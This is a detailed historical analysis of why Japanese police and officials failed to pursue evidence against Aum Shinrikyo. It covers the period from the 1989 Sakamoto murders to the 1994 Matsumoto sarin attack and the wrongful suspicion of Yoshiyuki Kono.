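The evidence that police hostility towards Sakamoto's law office hampered the investigation is poor. Kojima worked in the office and had good reason to complain, but the published extracts from his 2025 interview do not mention hostility from the police. Neither does the force's explanation of the delay, though few police forces would record a grudge against a victim's employer. Bad relations may well have made officers less willing to listen when lawyers accused Aum, but there is no good evidence that they changed a particular decision, and the errors the force has admitted could explain the failure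 on their own.

Sakamoto's fellow lawyers organised their own campaign. Yuji Nakamura, who had trained with Sakamoto, told the Public Security Intelligence Agency in November 2025 that he joined a nationwide lawyers' group for the family in January 1990 and attended its meetings every week. In December 1990 a lawyer was still preparing to offer 20 million yen for information.

### The map to the child's grave

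By then the police had received a map from Kazuaki Okazaki, one of the killers, who had fled Aum a few months after the murders and decided to blackmail it. The Japan Times' *The Asahara trial Okazaki tells of deals with guru police* (1997) reports his testimony about this at Asahara's trial.

Okazaki photographed the burial sites, including a utility pole near the child's grave in Nagano. In February 1990 he telephoned Asahara to ask for money, and Asahara refused. He then posted the photograph, maps and a letter about the child's body to the Kanagawa police and the Yokohama Law Office. Several days later he posted similar letters about the parents and telephoned again, and this time Asahara was ready to negotiate. Okazaki asked for 10 million yen, Asahara subtracted the 1.7 million Okazaki already had, and Aum paid him the remaining 8.3 million. Okazaki went to a post office in Yokohama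 and stopped the second batch of letters.

The police therefore knew about only one grave. Kojima confirms that the police and the law office each received an anonymous letter around February 1990, and that a search based on the map found no remains. Neither his account nor Okazaki's testimony explains why the search failed. The mountains of Nagano are usually under snow in February, which would have made digging difficult and could have hidden landmarks. A hand-drawn map can also be wrong by a few metres. But the photograph showed a fixed object, so the police could have dug systematically around it once the ground thawed, though if they did return, they did not find the body.

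The police had reason to doubt the letter after the search failed, since well-known disappearances attract hoaxes. But they should have doubted it less in September 1990, when they identified Okazaki as the writer and learned that the map came from a man who had recently left the group they suspected. Okazaki told them that he had lied and that Aum was not involved. He later testified that he had denied Aum's involvement because "the facts were too frightening".

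He kept meeting investigators regularly while contacting Aum to find out whether it planned to harm him. The police could have taken him to Nagano and tested his story against the map. They could also have examined his finances, because he might have struggled to explain a payment of 8.3 million yen. An offer of protection might have helped, since he feared assassination, but he would still have had another reason to lie because he had taken part in three murders. A court eventually sentenced him to death despite his confession.

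Okazaki decided to give himself up in the spring of 1995. Police found the bodies that September and confirmed that one set of remains was Tatsuhiko's, according to the Associated Press' *Infant Confirmed as Suspected Cult Victim*. The failure to find the child's body in 1990 probably did more harm than any other failure in the inquiry. Finding it would have turned a disappearance into a murder case and made it hard for Okazaki to claim that his letter was a lie.

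### How the police explained the delay

In a 1997 internal record of the case, the Kanagawa police attributed the delay to mistakes in the initial investigation and to Aum's status as a religious corporation. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported this in February 2004, according to Murakami and colleagues.

The Religious Corporations Act did not limit criminal investigations, so the second reason suggests that officials were reluctant to act. The record calls for caution, because the police had some interest in blaming a respectable principle as well as their own mistakes. Still, former MPD detectives have described a similar attitude. One of them, Masayuki Kubo, said in 2018 that the police could not apply for a warrant without solid evidence, because a mistaken investigation could have become a constitutional issue. That standard was stricter than the law required for a search.

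The police also had a principle of staying out of civil disputes, and they regarded religious quarrels between parents and adult children as private matters. This was reasonable for some of the families' complaints, but it could not justify treating the disappearance of three people the same way.

A journalist who covered the National Police Agency told Murakami and colleagues that police forces also feared provoking a mass suicide. Followers of the Peoples Temple, an American religious group, had died this way in Guyana in 1978. Murakami and colleagues also mention the Branch Davidians, but the siege of that group in Texas was in 1993, so it cannot explain decisions made in 1989 or 1990.

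An earlier Japanese case also gave reason for caution. In 1979 and 1980 the press accused a small group called the Ark of Jesus of abducting young women. Police arrested its leader, but prosecutors dropped the case, and members later resumed their communal life. Unlike the Sakamotos, however, those women could be found and could speak for themselves.

The press put little pressure on the police. Of the journalists Murakami and colleagues interviewed, 18 per cent said the Sakamoto case first made them think Aum was dangerous, a larger share than named any other event before the subway attack. Only about 8 per cent of the journalists had pursued the group after becoming concerned. Many of the others said they had held back because the police were not investigating. One television reporter regularly asked the Kanagawa police about progress, but for years there was none.

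### The evidence at the end of 1990

By the end of 1990 the police had several pieces of evidence that pointed to Aum, each with a different weakness.

| Evidence | What it suggested | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses, wallet and baby carrier left in the flat | The family had not left willingly | No link to a particular attacker |
| Aum badge | An Aum member had been in the flat | A client could have given it to Sakamoto |
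| Sakamoto's dispute with Aum | Motive, and people to interview | Motive does not prove involvement |
| Letter, photograph and map | The child was dead and the writer knew where he was | Anonymous at first, and the search found nothing |
| Identification of Okazaki | The letter came from a former Aum member | He said that he had made it up |

This evidence was probably enough for a judge to authorise a search of Aum's headquarters for signs of abduction, because the badge, the dispute and the map all pointed to Aum. It was not enough to convict anyone of murder, which requires more evidence than a search warrant does. The police had no bodies, no confession and no known forensic evidence that placed a particular person in the flat.

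The Kumamoto police obtained warrants for the Namino raids of 22 October 1990 on suspicion of a much less serious offence, forging documents for a land deal. Many people thought the real purpose of the raids was to look for evidence in the Sakamoto case. Asahara said so too, and called the raids religious persecution. The police found little because Aum had informants in the force and hid its military equipment beforehand.

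The Kumamoto police also arrested Aoyama and Hayakawa. Within about two months, two of Sakamoto's killers had come to police attention: one force had questioned Okazaki, and another had arrested Hayakawa. Okazaki had not named Hayakawa to the police, which limited what detectives could ask Hayakawa about. But they still had good reason to ask him where he had been on the night of 4 November and to compare his answers with Okazaki's.

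The MPD later had a chance as well. The broadcaster NHK reported in 2015 that the MPD had received a tip about an Aum member's involvement and begun investigating Aum's Tokyo premises in 1991. It stopped after two months because the murders had taken place in Yokohama, outside its jurisdiction.

### What solving the case would have prevented

*Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by the former police official Takashi Kakimi, argues that a determined effort to solve the Sakamoto case might have stopped Aum's later killings. Several of the family's killers became central to Aum's later violence, which supports this argument. Besides Okazaki and Hayakawa, the killers were Hideo Murai, Tomomitsu Niimi, Tomomasa Nakagawa and Satoru Hashimoto.

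Murai took part in the Matsumoto attack and was in charge of carrying out the Tokyo attack, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Nakagawa, a doctor, helped plan the Tokyo attack, and Niimi was one of the drivers and lookouts. Niimi was also the suspect in the January 1995 VX attack on Hiroyuki Nagaoka, who led an association of Aum's victims. Arresting these men in 1990 would have removed them at least two years before Aum made sarin.

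If the police had arrested the Sakamoto family's killers before the sarin attack, other Aum members might have taken their places. Masami Tsuchiya, the chemist who developed the sarin, had no part in the murders, and Aum had plenty of money and recruits. If the killers had implicated Asahara, as Okazaki eventually did, the police could have arrested the one person whose orders the others treated as sacred. Otherwise, Asahara might have remained free, with even more reason to hide what his followers were doing.

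Even so, the raids of October 1990 suggest that a murder investigation would have disrupted the weapons programme. Although those raids concerned forged land documents and Aum knew about them in advance, they reportedly led it to suspend its military preparations for a time. A murder case would have given the police grounds to return repeatedly, question more members and search for bodies, vehicles and weapons. It would probably have prevented the sarin attacks, which killed 22 people by current counts, although some of Aum's other violence might have continued.

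## Answering complaints, health alarms and abductions

While the Sakamoto inquiry stalled, public offices kept receiving other complaints about Aum. Parents and relatives had been telling police since 1989 that Aum kidnapped and beat recruits and members of their families, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Over the next five years, police and local officials also heard from villagers, neighbours, an innkeeper's family and a group of lawyers. Few complainants alleged anything as grave as the murder of a family, but most described an offence or nuisance that some office had the power to investigate.

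### The land dispute at Namino

In May 1990 residents of Namino, a village in Kumamoto Prefecture, organised against Aum's plan to build a commune there, and both sides brought legal complaints. The National Land Use Planning Act required the parties to large land deals to notify the authorities, and the Kumamoto police suspected that Aum had broken this law and forged documents in the process.

On 22 October a joint investigation team searched Aum premises in Tokyo and four prefectures. Police arrested Aum's lawyer, Yoshinobu Aoyama, and two other senior members, Kiyohide Hayakawa and Hisako Ishii. The Senate staff's chronology lists Aum members as "found guilty" that month, which is probably a mistaken reference to these arrests.

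Murakami and colleagues remark that the operation was very large for a technical offence. The operation is the best evidence that police could act against Aum when they chose to. Police had angry complainants and documentary evidence, and the Sakamoto case probably gave them a second motive.

A police account of how Aum armed itself, on the Public Security Intelligence Agency's website, lists the raid among the events that the group regarded as state oppression. The raid cannot have prompted Aum to start arming, because the group had already sprayed bacterial cultures around Tokyo in the spring.

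In August 1994 the village settled the dispute by agreeing to pay Aum to leave. This payment may have discouraged other local authorities from opposing Aum, as may the fact that the police had gained almost nothing from their largest operation against the group.

### The smell at Kameido

On 29 June 1993 five residents of Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, told the local environmental health office about a foul smell. Officials traced it to Aum's eight-storey building. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004), in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, reconstructed what followed:

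- On 30 June the office registered 41 complaints, some from people who had lost their appetite, felt sick or vomited. Officials asked to inspect the inside of the building, and Aum refused. They checked the surroundings, took air samples and began to watch the site.
- On 1 July neighbours saw mist coming from the roof and made 118 complaints. A dark, oily fluid collected on the side of the building. Officials took samples and put them in a refrigerator.
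- On 2 July, under pressure from residents, Asahara agreed to stop using the rooftop device and to clean and vacate the building.
- On 16 July officials finally inspected it. They found black stains on the walls but no equipment.

The incident looked like a nuisance, and the officials treated it as one. Japan's odour law allowed them to inspect business premises, and an occupier who refused could face a fine, but the officials could not force their way in. It is also unclear whether a religious headquarters counted as business premises. The police could have asked for a warrant on suspicion that somebody had injured the neighbours by releasing fumes. They would have needed medical evidence for that, and nobody studied the reported illnesses at the time.

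Testing the fluid would have been easier than a search, because the health office already held a sample and needed nobody's permission to examine it. But the office did not have the sample tested for microbes. In November 1999, after long negotiation, local authorities released the one remaining tube to a laboratory in Arizona. Bacteria grew overnight, and genetic analysis identified them as an anthrax strain used to vaccinate animals. Takahashi and colleagues found no sign that anyone had caught anthrax.

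It would be unfair to blame the health office for not suspecting a biological weapon, because nobody had documented an anthrax attack of this kind before. A routine culture might have shown only a mixture of bacteria, since only about a tenth of the colonies in the 1999 test resembled anthrax. But officials had received more than a hundred complaints, residents were sick, and the group had refused to let officials in. That was enough to justify asking a public health laboratory to identify the fluid.

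The matter ended when Aum promised to leave. The promise gave residents what they wanted, but it also gave Aum two weeks to remove the equipment before anyone looked inside. Minoru Kariya, who lived nearby, recalls in a memoir published by the Public Security Intelligence Agency that the neighbourhood association campaigned against Aum and collected signatures for its eviction. In February 1995 Aum abducted and killed his father.

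### The innkeeper and his daughter

In March 1994 Aum members seeking the assets of an inn owner from Kobayashi, in Miyazaki Prefecture on the southern island of Kyushu, drugged him and drove him to Kamikuishiki. His daughter was one of the abductors, and Aum held him for about five months, according to a Miyazaki District Court ruling of May 2000 reported by Kyodo. His family once went to the compound to rescue him, but followers turned them away.

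The family also asked the police and prosecutors for help, but officials took no action because the man was with his daughter, a believer. This misread the law, since abduction for gain and illegal confinement are crimes whoever commits them, and a daughter has no authority to decide where her adult father lives. Japan's Penal Code does exempt people from punishment for stealing from their parents or children, but that exemption does not cover abduction, or accomplices from outside the family.

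The daughter's presence made the case harder to judge from a distance, since a man might well travel across Japan to stay with his child. The police could have resolved the doubt by speaking to him alone. If Aum refused to produce him, they could have asked a judge for a warrant to search the compound, citing the refusal and the family's evidence about his money. No such request is known from the months when he was a prisoner.

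The case became much stronger once he was free. In September 1994 the Miyazaki police accepted a complaint that Aum had robbed him of the inn's takings. The Senate staff add that the police "charged" Aum, but the compulsory investigation began only after the subway attack. For about six months before then, the police had a living victim who could describe his abduction. He was accusing his own daughter, so nobody could still call the case a family's disagreement about a willing guest.

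The accusation had also been televised. The MPD equipment officer 神 writes in his Public Security Intelligence Agency memoir that he knew almost nothing about Aum before the subway attack, but remembered the footage of the Miyazaki victim accusing his own daughter.

The district court ordered Asahara and two senior members, Yoshihiro Inoue and Ikuo Hayashi, to pay 15.8 million yen, a little over a quarter of what the plaintiffs had sought. It cleared Aoyama, the lawyer, because the plaintiffs could not prove that he was involved. The ruling came five years after the raids on Aum, so it does not show that police had enough evidence to get the planners convicted in 1994, but they needed much less evidence to search the place where the victim said he had been held prisoner.

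Lawyers who fought Aum believe that a proper investigation of this case would most likely have prevented the subway attack. They may be right, because the case led directly to Kamikuishiki. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, the sarin plant there was nearly complete by late December 1994 and had already begun operating. Officers looking for evidence of a kidnapping that autumn would have had a good chance of finding the plant if their warrant had covered the right building.

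### The former nurse in Yamanashi

The Yamanashi police had a confinement case in their own prefecture, involving a former nurse. The same offence applied, and officers needed only to establish that Aum had kept someone from leaving, not what its wider plans were.

Cases like this often rested on one person's word against the group's. Yasuhiro Omine, a former senior detective in the MPD, said in 2018 that the police had to withdraw when Aum insisted someone had returned to the group of their own free will. A conversation at the compound gate could not show whether a follower was staying freely, because one too frightened to leave would have said the same thing as one who wanted to stay. Interviewing the person elsewhere, without other members present, might have made this clear.

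A victim who escaped could give a statement confirming the confinement, and police could then ask a judge for a warrant. Police later considered using the confinement cases as grounds for searching Aum's premises.

### The lawyers' warning about sarin

In April 1994, lawyers acting for Aum's victims told the Kanagawa police, who were in charge of the Sakamoto case, that Asahara had been talking about sarin in his sermons. According to the lawyers, the police did not properly consider the report or put Aum under surveillance. Aum released sarin in Matsumoto about two months later.

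In a sermon that month, Asahara told followers that aircraft sprayed him with poison gas wherever he went and that the next attack might be an atomic bomb. Andrew Marshall quoted the sermon in the 1995 article that Schreiber reprints in part. A detective could reasonably have taken these claims for paranoia, and a judge would probably have refused a search warrant based on the sermon alone.

Preparing to commit murder was already an offence, however, and the Courts of Japan judgment lists it among the charges for which Asahara was sentenced to death. According to the Ministry of Justice, work on the sarin plant began in November 1993, five months before the lawyers' report. The police could have begun without a warrant by interviewing people who had recently left Aum and asking whether the group was buying unusual chemicals. They could also have passed the report to Yamanashi, where the main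 compound was.

On 9 May 1994, senior Aum followers put sarin on the car of a lawyer on the victims' legal team. The lawyer was poisoned but survived.

The lawyers returned to the Kanagawa police in September to report that Aum was using a drug like LSD in its initiations, and in October to report a lynching at an Aum facility. These reports were much better grounds for an investigation than the sermons, because they described crimes that had already happened. Possession of LSD is illegal in Japan whatever its purpose, and drug investigators could have looked for traces in people who had just left the group. Even if the police had good reason to set aside the first warning, the later ones should have made them reconsider it.

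### The offices with their own inspectors

Lawyers for Aum's victims have also blamed several civil authorities, which had legal powers that did not require proof of a murder or an abduction.

| Office | Main power | What critics say happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Question taxpayers and examine accounts; search for evidence of evasion with a judge's warrant | No strict examination of Aum and its companies |
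| Labour standards | Enter workplaces and investigate labour offences | No action over dangerous work at Aum's sites |
| Building | Inspect buildings and order the correction of illegal ones | Officials knew of illegal construction but did not stop it |
| Fire | Inspect premises and order the removal of hazards | Officials knew of a clear breach but took no action |
| Education | Require parents to send children to school | Children at Aum sites went without public schooling for years |
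| Child welfare | Investigate suspected neglect and take children into temporary care | No intervention until after the subway attack |

Health offices belong on the list too. The journalist David Kaplan told Schreiber that health officials never checked Aum's clinics and laboratories.

These powers were weaker than police search powers. An occupier who turned away an inspector might face a penalty, but most inspectors could not enter by force, and the laws generally barred them from using an inspection to investigate crime. Each office could also find a reason to think Aum was another office's responsibility. A labour inspector, for example, first had to decide whether members who had renounced the world and worked without pay were employees.

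Fire inspectors probably had the best chance of reaching the chemical plant during routine work. Fire law covers the storage of flammable chemicals as well as exits and alarms, so an inspector could ask what was in a building without suspecting a weapon. Aum would no doubt have presented the plant as something else, as it did when police were about to raid. But a refusal or an implausible explanation would have put a second authority's concerns on record alongside the police complaints.

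Officials' dislike of Aum could make them less likely to see what was going on. *Aum Kids Not Allowed in Public Schools*, a press digest from April 1995, reports that Kamikuishiki had long refused to register followers as residents or let them use its public toilets. Education boards list school-age children from residents' registers, so the board could easily overlook a child the village had not registered. The digest also reports that three weeks after the subway attack, Yamanashi's education board barred Aum children from public schools because they might "influence the educational environment of local children", and denied that this was religious discrimination. Neither the village nor the board seems to have been particularly deferential to religion, but both kept the children at a distance when they could have asked how they were living.

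Asahara's fine for selling unlicensed medicines shows how quickly the authorities could enforce an ordinary regulation. He made 19 sales in eleven days in June 1982, and a court fined him 200,000 yen on 13 July. He had already taken up religion, but he did not yet have the organisation, lawyer and compound that an inspector would have had to deal with in the 1990s.

### Raising the cost of scrutiny

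Aum used the courts to punish its critics. According to Schreiber, it started more than 60 lawsuits within 18 months of becoming a religious corporation. Aum had plenty of money and one of its senior members, Aoyama, was a lawyer, so each new case cost it relatively little, while the newspapers, villages and parents it sued had to pay for a defence. Aum could therefore gain from a lawsuit even if it was likely to lose. The Osaka bar association considered disciplining Aoyama for apparently meritless suits only in April 1995, the month after the sarin attack.

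The magazine *Sunday Mainichi* began a series on Aum at the beginning of October 1989, and on 25 October Aum responded by filing a criminal complaint for defamation against the magazine's editor, Taro Maki. The TV Asahi programme that gave Asahara 17 minutes to reply to his critics did not return to the families' complaints. Its presenter, Yoshiro Mizuguchi, told Murakami and colleagues that the broadcaster had kept him in another room while Asahara spoke. Murakami and colleagues also mention reports that Aum sent a loudspeaker van to a producer's home.

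Aum members attacked some of the group's critics, using poison gas on the journalist Shoko Egawa in September 1994 and VX on Hiroyuki Nagaoka, who led the families' association, in January 1995. The lawyer Yuji Nakamura told the Public Security Intelligence Agency that the local police first suggested Nagaoka had tried to kill himself by drinking pesticide, because a test had apparently detected one. Nakamura thought it odd that someone living in central Tokyo would keep pesticide at home. Few doctors or detectives had ever encountered VX, but Nagaoka's work against Aum was a good reason to question the suicide theory.

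Officials also had a legal reason for caution. The Supreme Court of Japan, citing a 1952 precedent, held that investigations serve the public interest and that any benefit to a victim is incidental. Victims therefore cannot sue the state for damages over a poor investigation, but a group subjected to an unlawful search could sue. An officer who searched Aum and found nothing could expect a lawsuit, a press conference and an accusation of religious persecution, while one who ignored the innkeeper's family faced no comparable risk in court.

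### Scholars and the press

Favourable publicity made such accusations more credible. Some scholars of religion praised Asahara and his teaching after talking with him briefly and reading Aum's publications, without studying how members lived. Closer research might have corrected their views.

According to Murakami and colleagues, Nobutaka Inoue, who studies new religions, found that hardly any researchers had made Aum their main subject before the subway attack. Such research takes a long time, and Aum was not open to outsiders.

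Press coverage of Aum fell sharply after the Namino arrests, and Asahara reappeared as a television guest. In late 1991 he debated on a late-night discussion programme and appeared with popular comedians, one of whom, Beat Takeshi, said on air how interesting he was. A producer told Murakami and colleagues that critics were judging these programmes with hindsight, and that a broadcaster could learn something by letting Asahara talk. That is a fair defence of a single interview, but the programmes also helped make Aum look like a novelty while it was a suspect in an unsolved disappearance.

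Murakami and colleagues asked journalists who had sensed danger why they had not pursued the group. About 33 per cent said that Aum was not newsworthy or not their beat, 27 per cent that the police were not investigating, and 13 per cent that they were concerned about religious freedom. Only 2 per cent mentioned Aum's aggressive reactions, though others may not have wanted to admit they were intimidated. Journalists were waiting for the police to act, and because they did not report on Aum, the police did not have to explain their inaction.

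### Did the police hold back because Aum was a religion?

Several people close to the events think Aum's religious status helped protect it from the police. Omine said Aum used freedom of religion as a shield. The study on the Cabinet Office website concludes that Aum's religious status undeniably weakened investigators' resolve, even though six cases could have supported searches by the end of 1994. Nakamura, who had no reason to make excuses for the police, also names religion first among four "walls" that protected Aum. The others were jurisdiction, divisions within organisations and unfamiliarity with chemical weapons.

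Baffelli and Reader (2012), in *Impact and Ramifications*, describe a post-war consensus that religions deserved protection from the state even when they were annoying or scandalous. It is plausible that this consensus made the authorities afraid to investigate Aum, but Baffelli and Reader treat that as a question the affair raised, not as an established fact.

Much of the inaction has other possible explanations. Many complaints looked like the family quarrels that police regarded as private, and some adult children did want to stay. Several complaints, such as those about a bad smell or a sermon about gas, were also too weak on their own to prove that anyone was making gas or had attacked with it. Even the Cabinet Office study describes the legal grounds for searching all of Aum's sites at once as thin.

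Neither explanation fits the innkeeper's case well after September 1994. He was not a follower, he was free to testify, and he could say where Aum had held him. The reports of drugs and a lynching also went beyond a family quarrel. Caution about acting against a religious group explains these cases more convincingly, although distance and divided responsibility may have contributed to the delay.

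Namino shows that police could act against Aum despite its religious status. The kind of evidence involved may have made the difference. Detectives could prove that a land document was forged without asking what anyone believed, but many of the later complaints required them to decide whether a follower was staying willingly or what Asahara meant by a sermon. Officers who feared being accused of persecution had most reason to avoid those questions. Aum's religious status probably led the police to demand stronger evidence than the law required, especially where belief and consent were in dispute.

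Takashi Kakimi, who took charge of the NPA's Criminal Affairs Bureau in September 1993, gave The Japan Times (2025) a simpler explanation: "At that time, we did not recognize the group as a dangerous organization." If so, the bureau is unlikely to have been holding back from a threat it had identified. But he took the post nearly four years after relatives found an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' flat, and only two months after the complaints at Kameido. The evidence that might have changed the bureau's view was split among the Kanagawa police, the Kumamoto police and a Tokyo health office, which kept its share in a refrigerator.

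## Tracing the poison after the Matsumoto attack

On the night of 27 June 1994, senior Aum members parked a converted vehicle in Kitafukashi, a residential part of Matsumoto in Nagano Prefecture, and released sarin. *Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 1995) reports that the gas poisoned about 600 residents and rescue workers, 58 of whom were admitted to hospital. Seven people died soon afterwards. Within about six weeks the Nagano police had found a trail of chemical purchases leading to Aum, but their chief suspect was still a man who lived next to where the vehicle had been parked.

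### A land case before three judges

Aum had bought land in Matsumoto in June 1991. In May 1992 the former owner's lawyer asked the local branch of the Nagano District Court to cancel the sale, arguing that Aum had hidden its identity behind a dummy company. Three judges heard the case, and people expected their ruling in late June or early July 1994. All three lived in the same official residence, close to where Aum released the gas. Two had only mild symptoms, but the third went into hospital and the court postponed the ruling indefinitely, according to a February 1995 magazine article that Schreiber summarises.

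Police noticed the connection to Aum in early August, when they found that one of the casualties was a judge hearing a case about the group, according to *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*. They could probably have noticed it in the first week by asking what each victim did for a living and who might want to harm them. But detectives ask those questions when a victim seems to have been targeted, and this gas had drifted through a whole neighbourhood.

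A land dispute also seemed a weak motive for mass murder. Andrew Marshall, whom Schreiber quotes, was still asking in the spring of 1995 whether Aum would kill so many people to change the result of a civil case. Detectives who knew about the Sakamoto case had less reason to dismiss this motive, because Sakamoto had also been preparing to take Aum to court when he and his family disappeared.

### The man who called the ambulance

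Yoshiyuki Kono was a 44-year-old machinery salesman. In a lecture at Nagasaki University in December 2001, he recalled hearing a clatter from his back garden shortly before eleven that night. He found one of his dogs dead and the other in convulsions, and thought somebody had thrown poisoned food into the garden. When he went back indoors, his wife, Sumiko, was convulsing too. He called an ambulance, and within minutes his own sight began to darken. Sumiko's heart had stopped by the time the crew reached her, and she never regained consciousness. Four of the family's five members went into hospital.

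Several facts made the police suspect him. His emergency call came at 11:09 p.m., 29 minutes before the next one, according to The Japan Times (2014). The plants around his house had turned brown, and chemists found the poison in his pond. He also kept chemicals at home. Apart from the chemicals, all of this would have been true of anyone who lived beside the spot where Aum released the gas.

Kono had an innocent reason to keep chemicals, because he developed photographs and made pottery. On 28 June, detectives making door-to-door inquiries asked his eldest son whether the family kept any chemicals, and the boy showed them the room where they were stored. Kono said in his lecture that nobody had used the room for months, that it was thick with dust and that most of the containers were still sealed. By evening the police had a warrant to search the house. The warrant was for murder by a person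 unknown, although nobody yet knew what had killed the victims or whether it was an accident.

In Matsumoto, police got a warrant against a private householder within a day, before anyone had established that a crime had taken place. The court may have granted it too readily, as Kono and his lawyer thought. But its decision undermines former detectives' claim that police could not apply for a warrant against Aum without solid evidence.

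### Why chemists doubted the theory

Police took 23 containers from the house on 28 June, according to the study on the Cabinet Office of Japan website. The containers held potassium cyanide, silver cyanide, silver nitrate, copper sulphate, various metals and an insecticide called Sumithion, among other things. Officers returned on 30 June for more insecticide and three cans labelled Freon, and on 5 July for two cans of cleaning fluid.

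The discovery of cyanide alarmed the police, but the insecticide might have looked even more relevant. Sumithion is an organophosphate, part of a large chemical family that includes nerve agents, and doctors had suspected an organophosphate pesticide because the casualties had tiny pupils. An accident with garden chemicals was therefore a reasonable theory for the first few days, until laboratories identified the poison as sarin, which nobody could have made from the chemicals in the house.

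Experts told the police this. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan study, whose author was then an instructor at the army's chemical school, an officer showed the list to one of the school's researchers and asked whether Kono could have made sarin. The researcher immediately said it was impossible, and the officer asked him whether he couldn't find some way.

The instructor told his students that Kono was almost certainly innocent. He thought the culprit must have studied organic synthesis at university level or beyond, and had a proper laboratory and free access to chemicals. He later added that even a salesman with the necessary skill could not have made as much sarin at home as the attacker had used, and that the materials alone would have cost a great deal. He admits that the point about quantity came with hindsight, but it depended only on an estimate of the amount released, so the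 police could have asked a chemist about it in July.

### Briefings, headlines and interrogation

At about ten o'clock on the night of the search, the police told reporters that they had searched the house on suspicion of murder and seized several chemicals, some of them lethal. The statement was accurate, but it encouraged reporters to connect the chemicals with the deaths before anyone had evidence for it.

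The next morning the broadcaster NHK reported twice that Kono, who had raised the alarm, had told an ambulance crew he had made a mistake while mixing chemicals. Kono says that two of the three crew members had already told NHK he had said no such thing, and that the third told it the same later that day. NHK did not correct the story for almost a year. The newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported that police had taken mixing vessels from the house, but these were a pickling tub and the dogs' bowls. Another newspaper reported chemical stains in the garden, which a journalist had seen from a helicopter. They were heaps of weeds that Kono had left to dry on the stepping stones. Newspapers also emphasized that he had worked for a chemical company, although he had worked there in sales, twenty years earlier.

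Much of this account rests on the word of Kono, who had good reason to resent the police and the press. The profile *Kōno Yoshiyuki* supports the main point, however, reporting that information about the search quickly leaked to journalists, who spread the story of his guilt. Japanese crime reporters relied heavily on the police. In May 1995 The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Media Berated for Cozy Ties With Police* described newspapers printing countless stories about Aum, nearly all attributed to the police. In both cases reporters repeated the police view without testing it, which produced false reports about Kono and largely correct ones about Aum.

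The coverage may also have pressured the police. According to Kono, investigators were letting it be known that his arrest was only a matter of time, and he feared they would feel obliged to arrest him if the public demanded it. He therefore told everything he knew to university chemists and to experts brought by television stations, so that they could say publicly whether an office worker could make sarin. He believed this helped keep him out of custody.

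Kono left hospital on 30 July with a doctor's note limiting interviews to two hours. Detectives questioned him for seven and a half hours that day and another seven and a half the next. They gave him a polygraph test, with questions that assumed he had made the sarin and told his son to hide the containers. Detectives falsely told the son, who was in his first year of high school, that his father had confessed. On 31 July an officer Kono had not met before called him the culprit and spent more than forty minutes pressing him to confess. Kono refused to attend a third day of questioning.

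These interviews took place nearly four weeks after laboratories had confirmed that the poison was sarin. In June the police had seemed to be considering an accident, and a local pastor's wife had warned Kono that they intended to treat the deaths as gross negligence. They changed their theory to fit the sarin finding but still suspected Kono, and by the end of July they were asking him why he had made a nerve agent.

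### Identifying sarin

Scientists identified the poison within days of the attack. On 28 June a public health and pollution laboratory in Nagano tested water from Kono's pond and found sarin, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan study. The analyst could not believe that somebody had used a chemical weapon in Matsumoto and sent the sample to a national laboratory in Tokyo. That laboratory also found sarin, as did the Nagano police's scientists. The National Academies of the United States date the police laboratory's result to 3 July, six days after the attack.

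The Nagano laboratory used a gas chromatograph connected to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates a mixture by sending it through a long, thin tube, and each compound comes out after a characteristic time. The mass spectrometer then breaks up the molecules and measures the masses of the fragments, which form a pattern that helps identify the compound. An analyst would normally run a known sample of the suspected substance, called a reference standard, to check that both the time and the pattern match.

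Japan's civilian laboratories had no reference standard for sarin. The Nagano analyst later told the army instructor that identifying it without one had taken considerable effort. A chemist without a standard can compare the result with published data or work out the structure from the fragments, but is more likely to make a mistake. A false report of nerve gas would have caused panic and misdirected the police, so it was sensible to ask for a second opinion.

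The Tokyo police laboratory was much quicker in March 1995. A detective brought in a piece of cotton used to wipe the floor of a subway carriage at about 9:05 a.m., and the instrument identified sarin at 9:34, according to a chemist's recollection in the Cabinet Office of Japan study. The chemist had already thought of sarin because of Matsumoto. In Nagano, the instrument had also identified sarin within a day, but people needed most of the following week to become confident enough to announce it.

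That week mattered because the police searched Kono's house and the press declared him guilty while the public still did not know what the poison was. If detectives had received the first result on 28 June, even as a possibility, they would have had a reason to ask a specialist about the chemicals before telling reporters about them.

### From chemical purchases to Kamikuishiki

While some officers pursued Kono, others in the same force traced sales of the chemicals needed to make sarin. They found a front company that Aum owned and used to buy things without revealing its name. Akihiko Misawa, a police reporter at the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, credited the Nagano police with discovering this within a month of the attack, according to Schreiber. The book review *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* places the discovery in early August, when the head of the Nagano police reported to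 Takashi Kakimi at the NPA. The difference may be the time between finding the company and telling the NPA.

Such purchases are weak evidence on their own, because many of the chemicals have ordinary industrial uses. The Nagano police could have strengthened the evidence by finding out what the company claimed to make and whether it had any customers. Even without those answers, they now knew that a group with a case before judges who lived in the poisoned neighbourhood had been buying possible ingredients for the poison through a company that hid the group's name. By contrast, they had never found any of the necessary ingredients at Kono's house.

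The evidence about where Aum might be using the chemicals came from Kamikuishiki, where villagers had complained in July of foul smells near a building that Aum called Satyan 7. At the end of September the Kanagawa police told the NPA about a complaint that fumes had killed vegetation near the compound, and on 7 October the NPA ordered the Nagano and Yamanashi police to jointly collect soil.

A Nagano detective disguised as a hiker gathering wild plants collected a sample at the site. The Cabinet Office of Japan study describes it as soil from a stream running past Satyan 7. Because he collected it outside the building, the police did not need Aum's permission or a warrant. The NPA's forensic laboratory reported on 16 November that the soil from Kamikuishiki contained residue from sarin.

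### How soil can reveal a nerve agent

Sarin breaks down in water, so a chemist testing wet ground weeks after a leak may find none. Its breakdown products last much longer. The first keeps a part of the sarin molecule that most other nerve agents lack. It slowly loses that part and becomes methylphosphonic acid, which is very durable but less specific to sarin, since other nerve agents also produce it. Ordinary farm pesticides generally do not, so finding it in soil is a useful warning sign of a nerve agent.

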